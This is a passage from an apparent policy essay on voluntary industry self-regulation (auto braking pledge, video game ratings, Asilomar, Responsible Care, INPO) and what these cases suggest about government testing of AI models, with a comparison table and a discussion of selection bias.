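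NHTSA also justified the rule by pointing out that the technology had matured since 2016. The pledge may well have contributed to that by putting the systems into millions of cars. If so, the pledge helped the agency refuse a rule at first but later made it easier to write a stricter one.

Carmakers that had kept the pledge fought the automatic emergency braking rule, and their trade association and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider it. In November 2024 the agency made small technical changes but kept the September 2029 deadline (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The association sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

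On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule, although its press release is headlined *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA says that 2025 models still struggle at high speed and in poor light. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* also quotes the agency's worry that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which they then couldn't sell.

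Whether the public gained from the pledge depends on how protective it was compared with an earlier mandate. Suppose NHTSA had granted the petition and a mandate had taken effect in 2025, as the agency predicted. Under the present deadline of 2029, buyers instead get about seven years of voluntary braking systems, starting in 2022, and lose four years of the mandate. The pledge then had to be at least 57 per cent as protective as that mandate to leave them better off. If the deadline slips to 2031, the figure rises to 67 per cent.

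This comparison probably understates the benefit of the pledge. It leaves out systems that carmakers fitted before 2022, and a mandate by 2025 was an optimistic assumption, because the administration that took office in January 2017 told agencies to find two rules to repeal for every new one. On the other hand, some carmakers would have fitted the systems without the pledge.

### Video game ratings

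In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held a hearing on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. The same day, a coalition of more than 100 companies announced that they would rate their own products. They did so to head off a mandatory federal system, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The two senators said they would continue to pursue legislation.

Their Senate bill, the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, would have created a federal commission on ratings. The commission would have worked with the industry on a voluntary standard and judged whether the standard warned buyers adequately, according to the summary of the House version in ProPublica's *H.R.3785*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Video-Game Creators Draft Rating System* reported that companies would have a year to produce their own rating system.

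At a second hearing in March 1994, the companies made further pledges and Lieberman promised to "keep your feet to the fire" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). That July, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he and Kohl would withdraw the bill if game makers policed themselves.

AI developers have never had an offer like the one made to the video game industry. The sponsors of a bill to regulate games said what the industry would have to do for them to drop it, and they were able to keep that promise, at least for their own bill. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, and the bill went no further.

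The board's president later told senators, in *Congressional Senate Testimony from ESRB President Patricia Vance*, that its one central mission was to give parents and other consumers the information they needed. Her description of its purpose did not mention any threat of regulation. She may have been sincere, since a scheme that begins as a defence against regulation can come to employ people who believe in it.

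Ratings did little at first to keep violent games away from children, because publishers had made the promise but shops sold the games. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested the shops by sending in teenagers aged 13 to 16, without a parent, to try to buy games rated M (for ages 17 and over).

In 2000 shops turned away only 16 per cent of the teenagers who tried to buy a mature-rated game, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*, so about 84 per cent could buy one. The share who could buy one fell to 69 per cent in 2003 and to 42 per cent in the following survey, the FTC reported. It was 20 per cent in 2008, and 13 per cent in both 2010 and 2012. By 2012 game shops were stricter than the other sellers in the survey. The FTC found that year that 24 per cent of the teenagers could buy a ticket to an R-rated film, and 47 per cent could buy a music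 CD with a warning label.

So it took more than a decade for shops to enforce the voluntary scheme well. The FTC published results for each large chain by name, which gave chains a reason to improve. The industry also came under new pressure in 2005, when players found hidden sex scenes in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* and the board changed the game's rating to adults only. Game Developer reported that a federal bill that followed would have fined shops for selling M-rated games to minors and required the FTC to investigate the board. Publicity and fear of a law probably both helped, but the survey figures can't separate their effects.

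Congress never passed a mandate, but free-speech law is much of the reason. Several states and cities restricted sales of violent games to children, and the industry repeatedly defeated the restrictions in court. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's law by seven votes to two. The majority held that the First Amendment protects games as it protects books and films, and that California hadn't shown that violent games cause children to behave violently.

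The majority also considered the voluntary scheme in its judgment. It cited the FTC's surveys and reasoned that because the ratings already kept most such games from children, the state had no pressing need to close the small remaining gap. Voluntary compliance therefore counted against a mandate even after a legislature had passed it. California would very likely have lost even without this argument, since the court applied its strictest test and found several other faults with the law.

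In 1994 the courts had not yet settled many of the free-speech questions about video games, and a labeling commission would have been easier to defend than a ban on sales. The senators' threat was therefore more credible than it looks in hindsight. AI developers could also raise free-speech objections to a law requiring them to publish information, but they would probably find it harder to argue that letting officials test a model before release restricts their speech.

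### Gene research after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Researchers appear to have complied.

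About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They recommended going ahead with most of the work, under precautions matched to the estimated danger, and not doing a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and called for the use of weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

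Scientists with NIH grants had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their funding, but private companies didn't have to. This gap was one of the main arguments for a statute, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research wherever it took place. Maryland, New York and several cities passed their own laws, and legislators argued about whether a federal act should override them.

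None of the federal bills passed, but voluntary compliance doesn't seem to explain this very well. If it had been the reason, we would expect pressure for legislation to fall as evidence of good behaviour built up. In September 1977, however, *Science* reported that researchers in San Francisco had used a bacterial carrier for genes before NIH had certified it. Support for legislation was already collapsing when a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the breach that November, and it didn't recover.

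But estimates of the danger had just fallen sharply. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and broadly agreed that inserting foreign DNA couldn't turn the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Stanley Cohen, a co-inventor of the technique, produced evidence that bacteria could join DNA from other species on their own. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, citing the new evidence.

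The evidence wasn't the only influence, because scientists and universities had also lobbied hard against the bills. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that politics affected the reassessment itself. She says the experts concentrated on whether one weakened strain could start an epidemic, and paid less attention to other organisms and to risks for laboratory workers. Even if she is right, the belief that the danger was smaller moved legislators, whether or not it was well founded.

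Companies' voluntary compliance came too late to explain why the bills failed. NIH added a formal procedure for voluntary submissions in 1980, two years after the last serious attempt to pass a statute. A company could ask the NIH committee to review its work while keeping its trade secrets confidential. Eli Lilly and Genentech, which were developing human insulin, were among the companies that asked for approval to grow modified bacteria in volumes above the guidelines' 10-litre limit.

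The companies had good reasons to cooperate even without a bill before Congress. They needed the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell insulin, and a company that had ignored the accepted precautions would have struggled to defend itself if somebody had fallen ill. Voluntary submission may still have kept the subject off the agenda after 1980, but by then NIH was relaxing the guidelines every year or two because the feared accidents hadn't happened.

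Government testing of AI could in principle have the same effect, by showing legislators that a danger is smaller than they thought. But so far, estimates of the danger have mostly risen, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The next year a leak from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Chemical companies had good reason to expect harsher regulation, and the public hardly distinguished one company from another.

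Canada's chemical association launched a safety code called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American association adopted it in 1988. Companies had to accept the code to remain members. It covered accident prevention, emergency planning, pollution, transport, worker safety and the handling of products by customers. But members assessed their own progress. The American association required no outside certification until the mid-2000s, and during the 1990s it had no effective penalty for companies that did little to follow the code.

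In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the code reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996 and compared members' toxic releases with those of other companies, adjusting for each factory's size and industry. Members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with. After the code began, they improved no faster than non-members, and apparently more slowly.

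Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reached a similar conclusion using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that join may differ from those that don't, so the economists used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of joining from those differences. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by how toxic each chemical is, by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution from all the plants fell by about 4 per cent a year over the period, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years' progress.

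The code seems to have worked much better at preventing accidents. In a companion article of the same year, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that it cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent, a reduction of three accidents a year for every 100 plants. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies seem to have followed the part of the code that served their own interests, much as OpenAI served its own when it quickly fixed the flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent.

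Responsible Care didn't prevent stricter rules. In 1986, before the American scheme had started, Congress required companies to report their toxic releases to the public, and researchers later used those reports to check the code. Congress ordered new rules on chemical accidents in 1990. The workplace safety regulator issued its rule in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1996. The code may have softened these rules, some of which resemble it, but legislators were unlikely to do nothing after a disaster on the scale of Bhopal.

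### The nuclear operators' institute

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened American nuclear companies in much the same way. A presidential commission told them to set and police their own standards of excellence, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

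INPO checks its members much more closely than the chemical association did. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' reactors spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch people work, interview them and grade the plant from 1 to 5. At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how every plant has done, and those whose plants got poor grades have to face the others. The industry's joint insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

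In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of the institute, Joseph Rees explains why companies accept this. Another meltdown anywhere could close everybody's reactors, so each company has a strong interest in how the worst one behaves. Utilities in the 1980s also rarely competed for the same customers, so they could share their mistakes without losing much business. Frontier AI developers may have a similar interest in each other's safety, but they compete for the same customers and have more to lose commercially by sharing their mistakes.

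Rees also emphasises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he calls the gorilla in the closet. The NRC licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at each site, and can shut a plant down. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on these powers. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

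American reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to roughly one or fewer by the late 1990s. The NRC imposed many new requirements over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors also both failed to notice that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers there discovered in 2002.

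INPO did forestall one rule for a while. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training nuclear plant staff. The industry had begun to accredit its training programmes through INPO, and in 1985 the NRC relied on this accreditation and published a policy statement instead of a rule. Public Citizen sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had wanted binding requirements, and the NRC issued a training rule in 1993.

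The case closely resembles the ruling against the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated chemical tests. The delay probably harmed the public less in the nuclear case, because the NRC treated INPO's accredited programmes as meeting the new rule, and most plants already complied on the day it took effect.

INPO's reports are confidential, like the results of American AI testing, and critics have complained about INPO's secrecy for decades. Confidentiality does less harm when a regulator can enter the control room and inspect it directly. The White House accord gives no federal official similar access to an AI developer.

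### Ten schemes compared

The table sets these five schemes beside the voluntary programmes for chemicals, nanomaterials, crops and food ingredients.

| Scheme | Threat of a rule | Breadth | Verification | Accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking pledge, 2015–16 | A petition, to a regulator that preferred a pledge | Over 99 per cent of sales | Carmakers' own reports, published | None | Rule refused in 2017, ordered by Congress in 2021, due to apply in 2029 or later |
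| Video game ratings, 1994 | A bill that its sponsors offered to drop | Most publishers, then most large shops | Undercover shoppers sent by the FTC | None | No federal mandate; courts struck down state laws |
| Gene research, from 1974 | Federal bills and local laws | Nearly all university laboratories; unknown for companies | Conditions on grants; none for companies | None | Federal bills failed as estimates of the danger fell |
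| Responsible Care, 1988 | Strong | Most large producers, few small ones | None from outside until the mid-2000s | Bhopal, beforehand | New rules anyway |
| Nuclear institute, 1979 | Strong, from an existing regulator | Every operator | Inspections by peers | Three Mile Island, beforehand | New rules anyway; one on training delayed until 1993 |
| Negotiated chemical tests, 1981–84 | Strong, from a statute and a court order | One chemical or group at a time | Regulator could review data but not punish delay | None | Replaced rules until a court objected |
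| High-volume chemicals, 1998 | Explicit but slow | 69 per cent of chemicals by 2004 | Published data | None | Rules for some of the chemicals left over |
| Nanomaterials, 2008 | Vague | Under 10 per cent of materials | No check on what companies left out | None | Mandatory reporting in 2017, without new tests |
| Engineered crops, 1992 | Mandatory notice, proposed in 2001 | Apparently every crop sold | Officials read companies' summaries | StarLink maize, 2000 | Notice never made final |
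| Food ingredients, 1997 | Weak until 2025 | Unknown | Officials review only what companies send | Tara flour, 2022 | Still voluntary, now in question |

No single column in the table explains the outcomes. Participation was almost complete for both braking systems and engineered crops, but only the carmakers became subject to a mandate. INPO had by far the best verification, yet it still operated alongside a growing body of rules. The food ingredient notices have lasted nearly thirty years with some of the worst verification.

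The "Accident" column is weak evidence that voluntary action can't hold off regulation after a great disaster. Both industries that suffered one got stricter rules, but their companies volunteered because of the disaster, when some new regulation was already very likely. A scheme with a long record before its first disaster would be a better test, and none of these ten provides one. StarLink and tara flour were too small to count.

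### Cases that are easy to miss

These ten cases were chosen for their different outcomes, so they can suggest how voluntary schemes work but not how often such schemes forestall a rule. Trying to pick typical cases wouldn't have solved this problem, because historians and economists mostly study schemes that lasted, failed spectacularly or ended up in court.

A scheme that collapsed in its first year leaves few records, perhaps only a press release, and if the government then passed a law, people remember the law instead. The nanomaterials programme was nearly forgotten in this way. We know about it mainly because an agency and a campaign group both published reports on how few companies had joined.

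Schemes that nobody ever challenged are just as hard to find. If a modest promise satisfies everyone before a legislator drafts a bill, there is no bill or hearing to study. The promise could have forestalled regulation in the most effective way, but the record would look the same if nobody was ever going to regulate.

Suppose companies start 100 voluntary schemes. Twenty collapse early, and a law replaces each of them. Another 40 are never challenged, and the remaining 40 lead to a public fight over regulation, which the companies win half the time. A researcher who finds only the fights will conclude that voluntary schemes prevent regulation in 50 per cent of cases. Including the early failures lowers the figure to 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. Counting the unchallenged schemes as successes raises it to 60 out of 100, but that assumes they all prevented a rule, and perhaps none did.

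The selection could also distort the comparison between schemes. Strong threats produce hearings, petitions and lawsuits, so historians are more likely to write about schemes that began under a strong threat. If schemes that began under a weak threat usually fade away unnoticed, the known cases will make volunteering under a weak threat look more effective than it is, because they include only the survivors, such as the food ingredient notices.

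A researcher could reduce the problem by starting from a list made before anyone knew the results. American agencies announce many of their voluntary programmes in the Federal Register, so one could take every programme announced in, say, the 1990s and trace what happened to each. Industries that were threatened with a rule but volunteered nothing would need a separate list, perhaps drawn from bills and proposed rules of the same years. Comparing the two groups would still be difficult, because industries that volunteer may be the ones that expect to lose a fight over regulation, but the comparison would at least include failures and cases that drew little attention.
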